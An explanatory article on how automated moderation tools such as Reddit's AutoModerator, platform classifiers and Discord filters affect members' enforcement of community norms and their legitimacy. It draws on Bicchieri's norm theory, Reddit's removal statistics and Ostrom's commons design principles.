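# Automated moderation and community enforcement: what happens to members' norms and their legitimacy

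## What are community enforcement, automated moderation and legitimate norms?

Content moderation means reviewing what people post online, removing or hiding what breaks the rules, and sanctioning the people who posted it. Large platforms pay staff to do some of it. Members do much of the rest by voting posts down, arguing with rule-breakers, reporting them, and, in many communities, serving as unpaid moderators. Software, from simple keyword filters to language models, does a growing share. This raises the questions of whether members go on upholding their rules once software enforces them, and whether they still accept the rules and whoever enforces them.

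Much of the evidence comes from Reddit, a site made up of topic communities called subreddits. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, a 2024 filing to the State of California, describes two layers of rules. The company's safety teams enforce one content policy across the whole site, while the users who create and maintain each subreddit write and enforce that subreddit's rules.

### One post, two communities

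A hypothetical subreddit about home repair forbids advertising. A member who owns a roofing firm posts an advertisement thinly disguised as advice. Several readers downvote it. One replies that the group does not allow advertisements, and another reports the post to the moderators. A moderator removes it and leaves a comment naming the rule. When the roofer posts a second advertisement, the moderator bans the account.

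Downvotes, critical replies and reports are peer sanctions, meaning penalties or signs of disapproval that one ordinary member imposes on another. Volunteer moderators are unpaid members who can delete posts and ban users in one community. Community enforcement is the combination of peer sanctions and volunteer moderation. *Learning and enforcing a cultural consensus in online communities* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2022) calls the moderators' part centralised and the members' part decentralised. Reddit's content policy likewise distinguishes between moderators, who shape a community's culture explicitly by enforcing rules, and members, who shape it implicitly through votes and discussion.

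Unlike the other peer sanctions, a report is private and depends on somebody else to act. The person who files it often never learns the outcome. According to *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag posts, most major platforms thank the reporter and promise a notification but offer no central place to follow a report. Facebook was one of the few that did.

In a community with a filter, software matches the same advertisement to a pattern and removes it before anyone reads it. Nobody downvotes, replies to or reports the post, and no moderator comments on it. The roofer may receive an automatic message or nothing, and everyone else sees a forum without advertisements.

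In automated moderation, software flags, hides or removes content, or restricts users, without a person deciding each case. Sometimes the community controls the software. Volunteer moderators choose the keywords and patterns for AutoModerator, Reddit's rule-based bot. Android Authority (2026) reported that moderators also choose whether Reddit's newer Rules Hub, which uses language models, flags suspected violations or removes them. Platform-run enforcement is instead designed and controlled by the company. Flagging leaves more decisions to people than automatic removal does. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) describes both on Wikipedia, where a program called ClueBot NG removes clear vandalism by itself and another system marks suspicious edits for human editors to decide on.

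The two imagined communities differ in more than whether they use software. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, in *The Virtues of Moderation* (2015), separates four choices: whether moderation is manual or automatic, transparent or opaque, before or after the fact, and centralised or decentralised. The filter in the example changes all four at once, but real communities mix them. When Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, collected public removal explanations from June 2022, they found that bots had posted all of those on r/AskReddit and human moderators all of those on r/science. Two other large subreddits, r/politics and r/technology, gave no public explanations. Whether a rule is enforced openly or silently therefore doesn't depend on whether a machine or a person enforces it. If silent removal by a filter weakens a norm, the cause may be the silence rather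 than the software.

### What a social norm is

In everyday speech, a norm is often just what people usually do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines the term more narrowly in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Bicchieri starts from what game theorists call mixed-motive games, where people's interests conflict but everyone can gain from cooperating. Advertising in the home-repair forum is one example, because each roofer gains by posting an advertisement, but all of them lose a useful forum if everyone does.

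A rule for such situations is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies, and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs:

- an empirical expectation, that enough other people follow the rule;
- a normative expectation, that enough other people think one ought to follow it.

For some members these two beliefs suffice, because they regard other people's expectations as legitimate and feel obliged to meet them. Others follow the rule only if they also believe that those people may punish or reward them. What counts as "enough" varies from person to person, so a small change in what members see around them may lead some to stop complying while the rest continue.

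The preference to comply is conditional, which gives a test for whether a member is following a social norm. Such a member would no longer want to comply if they came to believe that nobody else followed the rule, or that nobody minded if it was broken. A roofer who holds back an advertisement only because the filter would catch it fails this test, and would post it if the filter broke, whatever other people did or thought. A forum can therefore be free of advertisements because its members follow a norm or only because a filter stops them.

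Unseen enforcement could push the two expectations in opposite directions. Bicchieri holds that people form empirical expectations by observing conduct or its consequences. A filter hides violations, so members see near-perfect compliance and have good reason to think that others follow the rule. Designers have long used this logic. The lecture notes *Regulation and Compliance*, which summarise advice on building online communities, warn that showing members many examples of bad behaviour leads them to think it is common and expected.

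That impression may be fragile, though. Bicchieri points out that a norm about private conduct, which people cannot observe in one another, can keep its public standing while many people break it. She hypothesizes that such norms last longer than others but may decay very quickly once the scale of deviance becomes public. In a filtered forum, which resembles this case, a week without the filter or a published count of removed posts could show members how many people had been trying to advertise all along.

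Normative expectations, by contrast, require some sign that other people disapprove, which the downvotes and replies in the first community supplied. Jhaver and colleagues draw on earlier research to describe three ways people learn a community's norms: watching what others do and what happens to them, reading codes of conduct, and acting and getting feedback. Silent filtering leaves onlookers no consequences to watch. The written rules remain, but the author of a removed post gets feedback only if the software sends a message. A newcomer who reads a posted rule might reasonably infer that members care about it, or equally that only the company does.

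*Breaking the Silence* (Sasse and Grossklags, 2023) tested how moderation affects perceived norms in an experiment with 839 German-speaking participants, 825 of whom were included in the analysis. Participants imagined joining a Facebook group for residents of their town and read posts by two women that had drawn sexist replies. The researchers varied whether a moderator had deleted the replies and whether the moderator had reprimanded the people who wrote them publicly, privately or not at all. On a scale from 0 to 5, participants rated the frequency of sexism in the group at 2.06 when the replies had been deleted and 3.37 when they stayed up. Deletion also made sexism seem less accepted. When the replies stayed up, a public reprimand signalled disapproval nearly as strongly as deletion did. Participants thought sexism was more common when the moderator combined deletion with a public reprimand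 than when the moderator only deleted the replies.

These results favour deletion on both expectations, but every deletion in the experiment left a notice that the moderation team had removed a message. The researchers argued that people can infer disapproval from a deletion only if they know it happened. A filter that leaves no trace would plausibly still affect perceived frequency but not perceived disapproval. The experiment did not test this, and it measured first impressions of an imaginary group, not the beliefs of long-standing members.

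How much the loss of visible sanctions matters also depends on the theory of norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as group rules that sanctions and social pressure typically keep in place. On that view, members who stop sanctioning one another remove one of the norm's main supports. Bicchieri allows that people may follow a social norm that nobody enforces. In that case, sanctions matter mostly as evidence of what others expect and as a motive for members who would not otherwise comply.

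### Legitimacy of a decision, an enforcer and a rule

Legitimacy is the belief that something deserves to be accepted, even by the people it goes against. In moderation, people may hold this belief about a single decision, the enforcer or the rule. The roofer may support the ban on advertising and trust the moderators, yet insist that this post was advice. A long-time member may agree that it was an advertisement but object to software deleting it before anyone read it. Someone else may think the ban is foolish even if the moderators apply it fairly.

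The distinction matters because an appeal can correct a bad decision but does nothing for a member who rejects the rule. Disputed decisions are also common. *The Gray Area* (2026) examined 4.3 million entries from the moderation logs of 24 subreddits and found that moderators disagreed on one case in seven. A member who contests a removal may well have a moderator on their side, and the dispute need not be about the rule itself.

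Procedural justice, the view that people judge authority largely by how fairly it treats them, bears most directly on the legitimacy of decisions and enforcers, while Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources focuses on the rule and who had a part in making it. The lecture notes *Norms & breaching*, drawing on a 2012 handbook by Kraut and colleagues, list four things that raise compliance: the legitimacy of norms, commitment to the community, the chance to save face, and expected rewards or sanctions. They add that compliance rises when members influence how the rules are made.

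Legitimacy is also hard to measure. Sasse and Grossklags wrote three survey items for it, but participants' answers were so inconsistent across the three (a reliability of 0.43, where 1 is perfect) that the researchers dropped the scale. Their fairness items reached 0.87 and their trust items 0.92. Participants rated deleting a comment as less fair than leaving it up and criticizing it publicly, even though deletion did more to make sexism seem rare.

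### What automation might displace

Displacement means that automation causes members to lose their enforcement work, their motive to do it, or their say over the rules. Automation is often meant to take over the work. Grimmelmann counts the effort of flagging a post, removing it or appealing a mistaken removal among the burdens of moderation, and reports that Yahoo saved a million dollars a year in customer support by substantially automating moderation on its question-and-answer site. Members may be glad that they no longer have to report spam.

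A loss of motive would be more serious. An outside incentive or enforcer can reduce voluntary effort, which is called crowding out, or increase it, which is called crowding in. Crowding out can happen while everyone still agrees with the rule. Communities have expectations about posting and also about sanctioning. TeBlunthuis and colleagues discuss the expectations about sanctioning as "meta-norms", or rules about when and how one should sanction a violation. Members of the home-repair forum might still dislike advertisements but no longer think it their place to object to them.

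Moderators can hand enforcement work to a bot and still control the rules if they write the patterns it matches. A company's classifier, by contrast, may make decisions that the community would have made differently. Grimmelmann values members' voice in moderation both because it makes moderation work better and for its own sake, so on that view losing it is a harm even if the posts improve.

There are three competing predictions about how automated moderation affects community enforcement. The displacement prediction is that members enforce norms less because the software does it for them. The augmentation prediction is that the software handles routine cases and people enforce more, or better, where judgement is needed. The no-effect prediction is that the software removes posts without changing how people respond to the rest.

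| Outcome | Displacement | Augmentation | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Members report a smaller share of the violations they see | Members report a larger share, or report harder cases | The share stays the same |
| Critical replies and downvotes | Members leave correction to the software | Members correct more of what gets through | Members respond to each visible violation as before |
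| Volunteer moderator activity | Moderators do less overall, and some drift away | Moderators move their time to hard cases, explanations and rule-writing | Routine removals fall, and other work continues as before |
| Compliance | Holds where the filter works and falls where it does not reach | Rises even where the filter does not reach | Visible violations fall, but attempts to break the rule do not |

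Raw totals of reports cannot distinguish between these predictions. If a filter catches nine advertisements in ten, members see only a tenth as many and will report fewer, even if they are as willing to report as before. It is more useful to measure the share of visible violations that members respond to, or what members do when the filter is off. Compliance should likewise be measured by counting attempted posts, because a page without advertisements may mean that people stopped trying to post them or only that the software blocked them.

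Ordinary members and volunteer moderators may also react differently to the same tool. A filter saves moderators from repetitive removals, and they can still see its log and change its settings. Ordinary members see neither the log nor the settings, and they lose a chance to object to the posts the filter removes. Moderators could therefore become more active while members become passive. The distinction is less clear on Wikipedia, where ordinary editors do most of the moderating by undoing one another's changes.

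Many studies track how people behave after their posts are removed. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Users complied more after a removal by a bot than after one by a moderator's personal account or a shared team account, and fewer of them sharply reduced their posting. The study counted users as compliant if they neither withdrew nor kept getting caught breaking rules, so it would also count someone who had learned to word posts to get past a filter. The study was also observational, and bots may handle different kinds of cases from human moderators.

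Explaining why a post was removed can have opposite effects on how much its author and onlookers post. Earlier research found that authors who received an explanation posted less afterwards and had fewer posts removed. Jhaver and colleagues compared people who had commented in threads containing such explanations with similar users who had not. These onlookers went on to post more than the comparison group, and moderators removed their posts at about the same rate.

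## How much enforcement is automated, and who controls it?

In the second half of 2025, automated tools used by Reddit's volunteer moderators removed about twice as many posts and comments as the moderators did by hand. Whether communities have lost control of enforcement depends partly on who sets up the software.

### An AutoModerator rule, step by step

Chad Birch built AutoModerator to help moderate the r/gaming subreddit, and Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019). *OttoModerator*, the developer Dakta's notes to a bot modelled on AutoModerator, describes an AutoModerator rule as a mix of match conditions, which select posts and comments, and actions, which the bot takes on them.

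Turning a community's written rule into match conditions takes some guesswork. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026), a study of how moderators change their rules and their teams, quotes r/Minecraft's self-promotion rule in full. The rule asks members to keep self-promotion to a minimum, says posts whose main purpose is to advertise are unwelcome, and restricts outside links from new users. Software can easily check whether an account is new, but it can't identify a post's main purpose by matching words, so moderators have to guess which phrases advertisers will use.

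The moderators of the imaginary home-repair forum might write this:

```
type: submission
title+body (includes): "free quote"
author:
    account_age: "< 14 days"
    combined_karma: "< 20"
action: filter
action_reason: "Possible advertisement"
comment: "We don't allow advertising. A moderator will check your post."
```

The first line limits the rule to posts that open a thread. The second looks for a phrase in the title or text. Moderators can list many phrases or write a pattern that matches, for example, any phone number. The next lines limit the rule to authors whose accounts are less than 14 days old and have less than 20 karma, the score a user earns from other members' votes. The rule applies only to posts that meet every condition, so a long-standing member who offers a free quote gets through. Because of the karma condition, members' past votes help decide how the bot treats a newcomer's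 post.

AutoModerator checks each new post against rules the moderators wrote, usually within seconds, and carries out the action in any rule that matches. "Remove" takes the post down. "Filter" takes it down and puts it in a queue for a moderator to approve or remove, and "report" puts it in the queue but leaves it up in the meantime. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of how moderators use this queue, explains that it also includes posts that members have reported or Reddit's own spam detection has flagged. A moderator who removes a post from the queue may therefore be acting on a member's report, a rule the moderators wrote earlier, or a flag from Reddit.

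The last line of the rule determines what the bot tells the author. Here the bot replies in public and names the rule, so other readers could see the reply if a moderator later approved the post. Moderators can have the bot send a private message instead, or leave the line out so that it sends no notice. Shagun Jhaver, a computer scientist who has moderated several subreddits, told MIT Technology Review that such notices can teach authors what was wrong with their posts.

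AutoModerator can only act on what moderators can describe in its rules. It doesn't analyse images, which is a serious limit on a picture forum. Robert Peck, a moderator of r/pics and r/aww, works around this by having it check picture titles. Peck also has it look for parentheses, because automated accounts often use them.

Two newer tools change when a post is checked or what it is checked for. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a tool that compares a draft with the moderators' rules while the author is still writing. If a subreddit requires titles to end in a question mark, the author can't submit a post without one. The author learns the rule without anyone else knowing it was nearly broken. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) reports that Reddit's Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post goes against a rule's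 "intent", so it could at least attempt r/Minecraft's "main purpose" test.

### A platform classifier, step by step

A classifier is a program that estimates, from patterns in earlier examples, how likely a post is to break a rule. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, describe one that Facebook used on comments that might threaten or incite violence. It works as follows:

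1. The classifier gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1, which reflects how likely the comment is to break the policy.
2. If the score passes a first threshold, Facebook hides the comment. Readers can still find it if they change their settings to show all comments.
3. If the score passes a second, higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment at once and warns the author. An author who has broken the rules once in the recent past also loses the ability to post for a day.
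4. Other readers see no sign that the deleted comment ever existed.

Facebook may still remove a comment that scored below the thresholds if users report it, and other systems may exempt one that scored high enough for enforcement. So members' reports can still matter, but mainly for comments that the classifier has let through.

No list of forbidden words exists for a moderator to read or edit. The company writes the policy, trains the classifier and chooses the thresholds, and choosing a threshold means deciding which kind of mistake is worse. Suppose that the score is an accurate probability, *p*, that a comment breaks the rule. Leaving up a comment that breaks the rule does harm *H*, and deleting an acceptable one does harm *C*. Leaving the comment up then does an expected harm of *pH*, and deleting it does an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*. Deletion is the better choice when *pH* is greater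 than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the company thinks a wrongful deletion is nine times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold should be 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it should be 0.5. A community that valued open argument would want a higher threshold than one that mostly wanted to protect its members from threats, so a single company-wide threshold can't suit both.

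Reddit runs a similar system for its sitewide rules. According to Reddit's 2024 filing to California, its software automatically removes content that it flags as violations with high confidence and sends less certain cases to the safety teams. Moderators can make a cruder version of the same choice in AutoModerator, using "remove" for phrases they are sure about and "filter" for the rest.

### Chat filters

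On Discord, where people chat in separate communities called servers, each server sets its own filter. Its moderators enter words or parts of words, with an asterisk standing for any other letters, so "*milk" also catches "soymilk". Discord also supplies three lists of commonly flagged words, and moderators can exempt any word on them that their community accepts. When a message matches, the filter can block it before anyone reads it, alert the moderators, or temporarily stop the sender from chatting. According to *Auto Moderation*, Discord's guide for developers, a server can also attach a list of permitted phrases to a rule.

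Twitch, a live video site, has a filter that holds suspicious chat messages until one of the channel's moderators allows or rejects them. Checking messages before they appear is especially useful in live chat, where most of the audience would otherwise read a message before a moderator could delete it.

### Who writes, sees and reverses the decision

| | AutoModerator | Platform classifier | Discord's filter |
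|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | The subreddit's moderators | The company, which also sets the thresholds | The server's moderators, who can use Discord's word lists |
| Who sees the decision | Moderators, and also the author or readers if moderators set up a notice | On Facebook, the author of a deleted comment; other readers see nothing | The sender, and moderators if they set up an alert |
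| Who can reverse it | Moderators, though Reddit can overrule them | The company | Moderators can exempt the word, and the sender can then post again |

Communities do control AutoModerator, but only with Reddit's permission. Under the user agreement in Reddit's filing, moderators' rules must not conflict with the company's, and Reddit may overturn any moderator's decision or remove any moderator, for any reason or none. The agreement gives moderators no matching power over Reddit's decisions, though in practice they can approve posts that Reddit's spam detection has sent to their queue.

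Control by moderators also differs from control by members. The moderators of the home-repair forum could add a phrase to the filter one evening without telling anyone. An ordinary member whose post disappears may find it hard to tell whether the moderators or the company made the rule, especially if neither sends a notice.

### What Reddit's figures show

Reddit users created 2.2 billion posts and comments from July to December 2025. About 7% of that number, 154,198,211, were removed by moderators or administrators ("admins", Reddit's paid staff) or deleted by their authors, according to Reddit's announcement of its transparency report for the period.

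Moderators accounted for over 81 million of the removals, about 53% of the total. Automated systems, such as AutoModerator and apps that run on Reddit's developer platform, handled 68.6% of these, or about 56 million. Volunteers removed the other 25 million or so by hand, which is nearly 140,000 a day and roughly one in six of all removals.

The other 73 million or so, about 47%, are removals by administrators and deletions by authors. Administrators remove content both manually and automatically, but the announcement doesn't include a count of their automated removals. The 56 million automated removals on the moderators' side, 36% of the total, are therefore a minimum for the whole site.

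These figures show how each post was removed, but they are a poor guide to who made the decision. A moderator who removes a post by hand may only be confirming a bot's flag. A bot that removes ten thousand posts for the same phrase is applying a rule that moderators set once, perhaps years ago. People who dislike automation could reasonably object that nobody looked at those posts, and its defenders could answer that the community's own moderators chose the phrase.

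Older figures suggest that the company's share of removals has grown. Axios' *Reddit removed 6% of content on its platform in 2020* (2021) reports that a little under 5% of content was removed in 2019 and 6% in 2020. In 2020, staff removed 2% of content and moderators and their tools removed 4%, so the company made about a third of removals. Moderators' removals had risen 61% in a year, which Reddit attributed partly to heavier use of AutoModerator.

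The two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable, because the 2025 total includes authors' deletions and the 2020 percentages are rounded, but the difference seems too large for that to explain. Even if authors had deleted one in ten of the 154 million items, administrators would have made about 42% of the remaining removals. TorrentFreak reported more than 158 million removals for the first half of 2025, so the total has stopped climbing, at least for now.

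Some of the recent growth in Reddit's own enforcement comes from automation. In the second half of 2025, the company expanded its automated systems against hate and harassment, and the number of related enforcement actions tripled.

Reddit has since published a report for January to June 2026. In that period it removed 258,855 items in response to copyright notices, 19% more than in the previous six months (Van der Sar, *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*). Rightsholders outside the community request these removals, but the removals make up less than 0.2% of all removals in a typical half-year.

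### What the count leaves out

Reddit's totals cover only removals, so they leave out most of what ordinary members do to enforce norms. Members can downvote a comment until it is hidden, criticize it in a reply, or report a post that a moderator then decides to keep, and none of this adds to the total of 154 million. The growth of automated removal therefore can't show whether members now sanction one another less.

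Among the posts and comments that administrators reviewed, Reddit's systems had flagged 86.4% before users had to report them, according to the announcement. User reports therefore started only about one in seven of these reviews. In private chats, automation accounted for 99% of the flags.

The figure doesn't establish that software is displacing members' reports, because software can check a post as soon as it appears, before any member has seen it. The figure also concerns Reddit's sitewide rules, while members send many of their reports to subreddit moderators about local rules.

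### Why moderators automate

Volume is one reason communities automate enforcement. Reddit users created about 12 million posts and comments a day in late 2025, and unpaid moderators check them for breaches of local rules. Posts that open threads need particularly close attention. Between March and October 2018, moderation removed about 22% of them, or 17.4 million posts, according to research by Jhaver and colleagues reported in MIT Technology Review.

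Jhaver became interested in automation as a way to save time and spare moderators some of the strain of reading disturbing material. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others. They found that moderators relied heavily on AutoModerator but needed better ways to audit and share its rules. Peck, a moderator quoted by MIT Technology Review, called AutoModerator "my most powerful tool". According to the same article, though, it may not save time overall, since people still have to deal with its mistakes.

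Spam is another reason, and it accounted for 54% of administrators' removals in late 2025. It has become harder to recognise. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes stealth marketing by brands that hope chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini will mention them. OpenAI and Alphabet, Google's parent company, pay for Reddit content, and chatbots cite the site often, so a fake recommendation there may reach people who never visit it.

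The roofer from the home-repair forum now has a reason to post even if every member ignores the advertisement, because a chatbot may still pick it up. Downvotes and critical replies do little to deter someone writing for a chatbot, but removal still works. Reddit has responded with its own language models, which catch about 25,000 posts and comments a day, according to *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (Chen, 2026). That is about 3% of the site's average daily removals in late 2025.

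AI-generated posts create a different problem, because their text may break no written rule about content and contain no suspicious phrase. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher who also moderates the history forum r/AskHistorians, describes the effect on volunteers in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). She explains that the forum requires thorough answers and removes everything else, including jokes and bare links. Reddit's voting system favours whatever appears first, so the moderators remove quick replies to leave room for good answers, which take time to write.

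This policy gave experts an advantage, but a chatbot can get around it by producing a long answer in seconds. Moderators, who used to judge whether an author knew the subject, now also have to judge whether a person wrote the answer. Gilbert cites an estimate that AI generates about 5% of Reddit's content, compared with as much as 40% of LinkedIn's, and gives moderators part of the credit. The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to moderation, since the sites also attract different people and kinds of writing.

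Gilbert reports that ordinary members of r/AskHistorians also do this work, increasingly accusing one another of being bots or using AI. These accusations are a peer sanction, and by Gilbert's account they are usually wrong. The accused are often real people with expertise, and one was a famous historian with a long record in the forum. Many have disabilities or learned English as a second language, especially in former Commonwealth countries.

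The moderators now remove all public accusations. They stopped members from enforcing this norm because members enforced it badly. The moderators sometimes make the same mistake, and have banned real people whom they took for bots. The forum's policy allows some use of AI and includes an appeals system, but Gilbert has still seen people withdraw after a false accusation. The account comes from one moderator of an unusually strict forum and gives no counts, so it can't show how common these accusations are elsewhere on Reddit.

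## Why might members respect rules they enforce themselves?

By removing public accusations of AI use, the moderators of r/AskHistorians took some enforcement away from ordinary members. Research on shared resources suggests that a community may lose something when its members stop policing one another. The best-known version of this argument is in *Governing the Commons*, where the political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990) asked how some villages had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for centuries without ruining them.

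### Villages that policed themselves

Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as shared pastures, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is no longer there for anyone else. A herder who adds a cow gets all the benefit but bears only part of the damage, so the pasture is overgrazed if every herder does the same. Many theorists concluded that only private ownership or a strong outside authority could prevent this.

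Ostrom's counterexamples were mountain commons in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. The users made most of the rules and did most of the policing. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a regulation of 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and the official who enforced it kept half of the fines. In Japanese villages, "detectives" patrolled the closed commons on horseback and demanded cash and sake from anyone they caught.

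Records of fines survive for 1443 and 1486 from Castellón, a Spanish irrigation district, with 441 fines in one year and 499 in the other. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally. With about 200 recorded thefts, households took water illegally on about 0.8% of those 25,000 chances. The guards must have missed some thefts, but compliance would still have been about 97% if the true number was four times the recorded one. The fines were tiny, a few pennies at most.

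From these cases Ostrom drew eight design principles:

1. **Clear boundaries.** The community knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. **Rules that fit local conditions.** Neighbouring Spanish districts shared out water in different ways, depending on their terrain and water storage.
3. **A say in the rules.** Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
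4. **Accountable monitoring.** The people who check compliance are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. **Graduated sanctions.** Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and context of the offence.
6. **Cheap dispute resolution.** In Valencia, a water court has met outside the cathedral on Thursday mornings for centuries. It hears cases without lawyers and decides them at once.
7. **The right to organise.** Outside governments don't challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
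8. **Nested layers.** In larger systems, local groups handle local problems and wider bodies handle shared ones.

Ostrom called her list of principles speculative and did not claim that all of them were necessary. She chose these cases because they had lasted, so they show that communities can police themselves but not how often they succeed.

### Why monitoring pays the monitor

Ostrom argued that having a say in the rules does not by itself explain why people comply with them. People may readily agree to a rule but find it hard to obey during a drought, and later generations never took part in the original agreement. Every long-lived community she studied also invested in monitoring and sanctions.

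That creates a second problem. A farmer who confronts a water thief bears the cost alone, while everyone on the canal shares the benefit, so each farmer would prefer to leave the job to somebody else. Ostrom's answer was that monitoring can also benefit the monitor privately. A simple inequality expresses the idea. A member has reason to monitor when

*b* + *r* + *v* > *c*,

where *b* is the member's own share of the benefit from protecting the resource, *r* is any personal reward, *v* is the value of learning whether others comply, and *c* is the cost of monitoring. Earlier theorists had mostly compared *b* with *c*, which made monitoring look irrational in a large group.

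Well-designed rules make monitoring easier. In Valencia, farmers along a canal took water in a fixed order, so the next farmer in line waited nearby and could easily see whether the one before was wasting water or taking it out of turn. Across different commons, rewards for monitoring included a share of the fines, sake for detectives, and prestige for protecting the commons.

The value of information, *v*, was Ostrom's more original addition. She borrowed the idea of "quasi-voluntary compliance" from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who used it to describe taxpayers. They choose to pay, but only while they believe that others pay too and that the state punishes those who don't. Similarly, a farmer who checks on the neighbours and finds no theft learns that they are obeying too, so it is safe to keep following the rules. The farmer's commitment is conditional, much as Bicchieri's social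 norms depend on what people expect others to do.

Small penalties can also help maintain members' respect for the rules. A farmer who steals water once in a desperate year loses face and pays a few pennies, and the neighbours learn that the monitoring works. A heavy fine might turn a usually cooperative person against the rules. Repeat offenders threaten everyone's confidence in the rules, so their penalties can rise as far as banishment.

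Dispute resolution matters because even a simple rule is ambiguous. If each household must send one person for a day's work on the canals, somebody has to decide whether a child counts. If some households send children, those that send their strongest workers will feel cheated. People who make honest mistakes also need a way to correct them, or they may come to see the rules as unfair.

This argument can be read in two ways, with different implications for automation. Members may comply because they are confident that rule-breakers get caught, in which case any reliable enforcer can give them that confidence, as the state does for Levi's taxpayers. Or they may comply because the rules and the enforcement are their own, in which case an outside enforcer would weaken their commitment even if it caught more offenders. Ostrom's successful villages had both reliable monitoring and control over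 it, so it is unclear from those cases which mattered more. Laboratory experiments that give some groups an outside enforcer test this more directly.

### From pastures to newsgroups

Kollock and Smith (1994), in *Managing the Virtual Commons*, applied most of these principles to Usenet, a network of several thousand discussion groups with no central authority and roughly two million participants. They argued that the shared resource was bandwidth, meaning both the network's capacity to carry messages and the attention readers could give them. People could exploit it by posting at great length, ignoring a group's topic, or reading without ever contributing.

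Newsgroup members could detect offences with little effort beyond reading. Everyone saw the same messages, most of which carried the sender's e-mail address, and anyone could look up what a person had written in recent weeks.

Punishing offenders was much harder. Members could correct, insult or parody them, but could not fine them or keep them out permanently. When someone advertised a pyramid scheme in unrelated groups, including ones about motorcycles and astrology, some readers responded with abuse while others urged everyone to ignore it. Kollock and Smith noted that a reprimand can use more bandwidth than the offence.

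Usenet did poorly on other principles too. Newsgroups rarely had clear boundaries, and their membership could change quickly. Many wrote their own rules in files of frequently asked questions, which newcomers often skipped. Usenet had no court for settling disputes, so most arguments ended when the participants got tired of them. Some groups appointed a moderator to approve every message. Kollock and Smith compared this to Hobbes' solution to disorder, in which people give up some freedom to an authority in return for peace.

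They also imagined a "community kill file". Individual readers could already use a kill file to hide messages from people they disliked. In the shared version, members would decide, perhaps by majority vote, to block someone from the whole group. This automated filter would have satisfied the principle of collective choice, and it anticipated later tools that let members make rules.

### Which principles a filter can satisfy

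| Principle | In an online community | With an automated filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Approved members or a minimum account age | Can screen new accounts |
| Rules that fit | Each community writes its own rules | Possible if the community sets the filter; hard with one company-wide threshold |
| A say in the rules | Members debate or vote on changes | At risk, because moderators or the company control the settings |
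| Accountable monitoring | Members report posts, and moderators come from the community | Checks posts consistently, but members usually can't inspect it |
| Graduated sanctions | Criticism, removal, temporary ban, permanent ban | Can count past offences, but judges circumstances poorly |
| Cheap dispute resolution | Authors ask moderators to reconsider | At risk unless a person answers |
| The right to organise | The company respects local rules | Depends on whether the company's filter can override the community |
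| Nested layers | Local rules sit beneath sitewide ones | Can work at either level |

The clearest gain from automated moderation is consistent monitoring. A filter checks posts the same way at any hour, without favoring friends. It can also apply simple graduated sanctions, such as Facebook's one-day suspensions for repeat offenders.

A filter reduces *c*, the burden of monitoring in the inequality, to almost nothing, but only people who can read its log now get *v*, the information that made monitoring worthwhile. Ostrom estimated that about a third of Castellón's irrigators dealt with a guard in a typical year, so word of the monitoring spread. Members of a forum with a silent filter may never learn that it has caught anyone.

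Human monitors can also learn that a rule is wrong. A detective in the Japanese village of Hirano once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles in the closed commons. They believed that the headman had set the opening day too late and that they would lose their vegetables without the poles. The village fined them a donation to the school instead of the usual sake. A filter would have recorded thirty identical violations, and a moderator might have noticed a problem with the rule, but only by reading the log.

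Online moderators use similar discretion. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 members from 13 communities on Reddit, Discord and other platforms. One subreddit that banned self-promotion let members share their projects on a "Promo Friday". A UFO discussion group set up a separate channel with looser rules so that members could argue without disturbing everyone else.

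The researchers distinguished "shielding", removing harmful posts and people, from "shepherding", coaching members and reinforcing norms. Many moderators found shepherding the most meaningful part of the work but had little time for it. Software that took over shielding might therefore strengthen community enforcement, if moderators spent the time saved on shepherding. The study came partly from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, and recruited only a few communities, so it is better evidence of what moderators value than of how automation affects them.

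### A horror forum and 5,216 game servers

On 7 May 2014, Reddit began automatically subscribing every new user to NoSleep, a subreddit for horror stories that then had about 240,000 subscribers. That number doubled in less than a month. NoSleep had an unusual norm that newcomers were bound to break. Commenters had to treat every story as true, so even praising an author for a "nice story" was against the rules.

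Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, interviewed 12 people, four of them moderators, about a flood of newcomers to NoSleep. The title refers to 1994, when America Online connected its customers to Usenet and long-standing users complained that the newcomers had ruined their community. The interviewees thought NoSleep had come through its own flood largely unharmed, and they credited moderators, ordinary members and software together.

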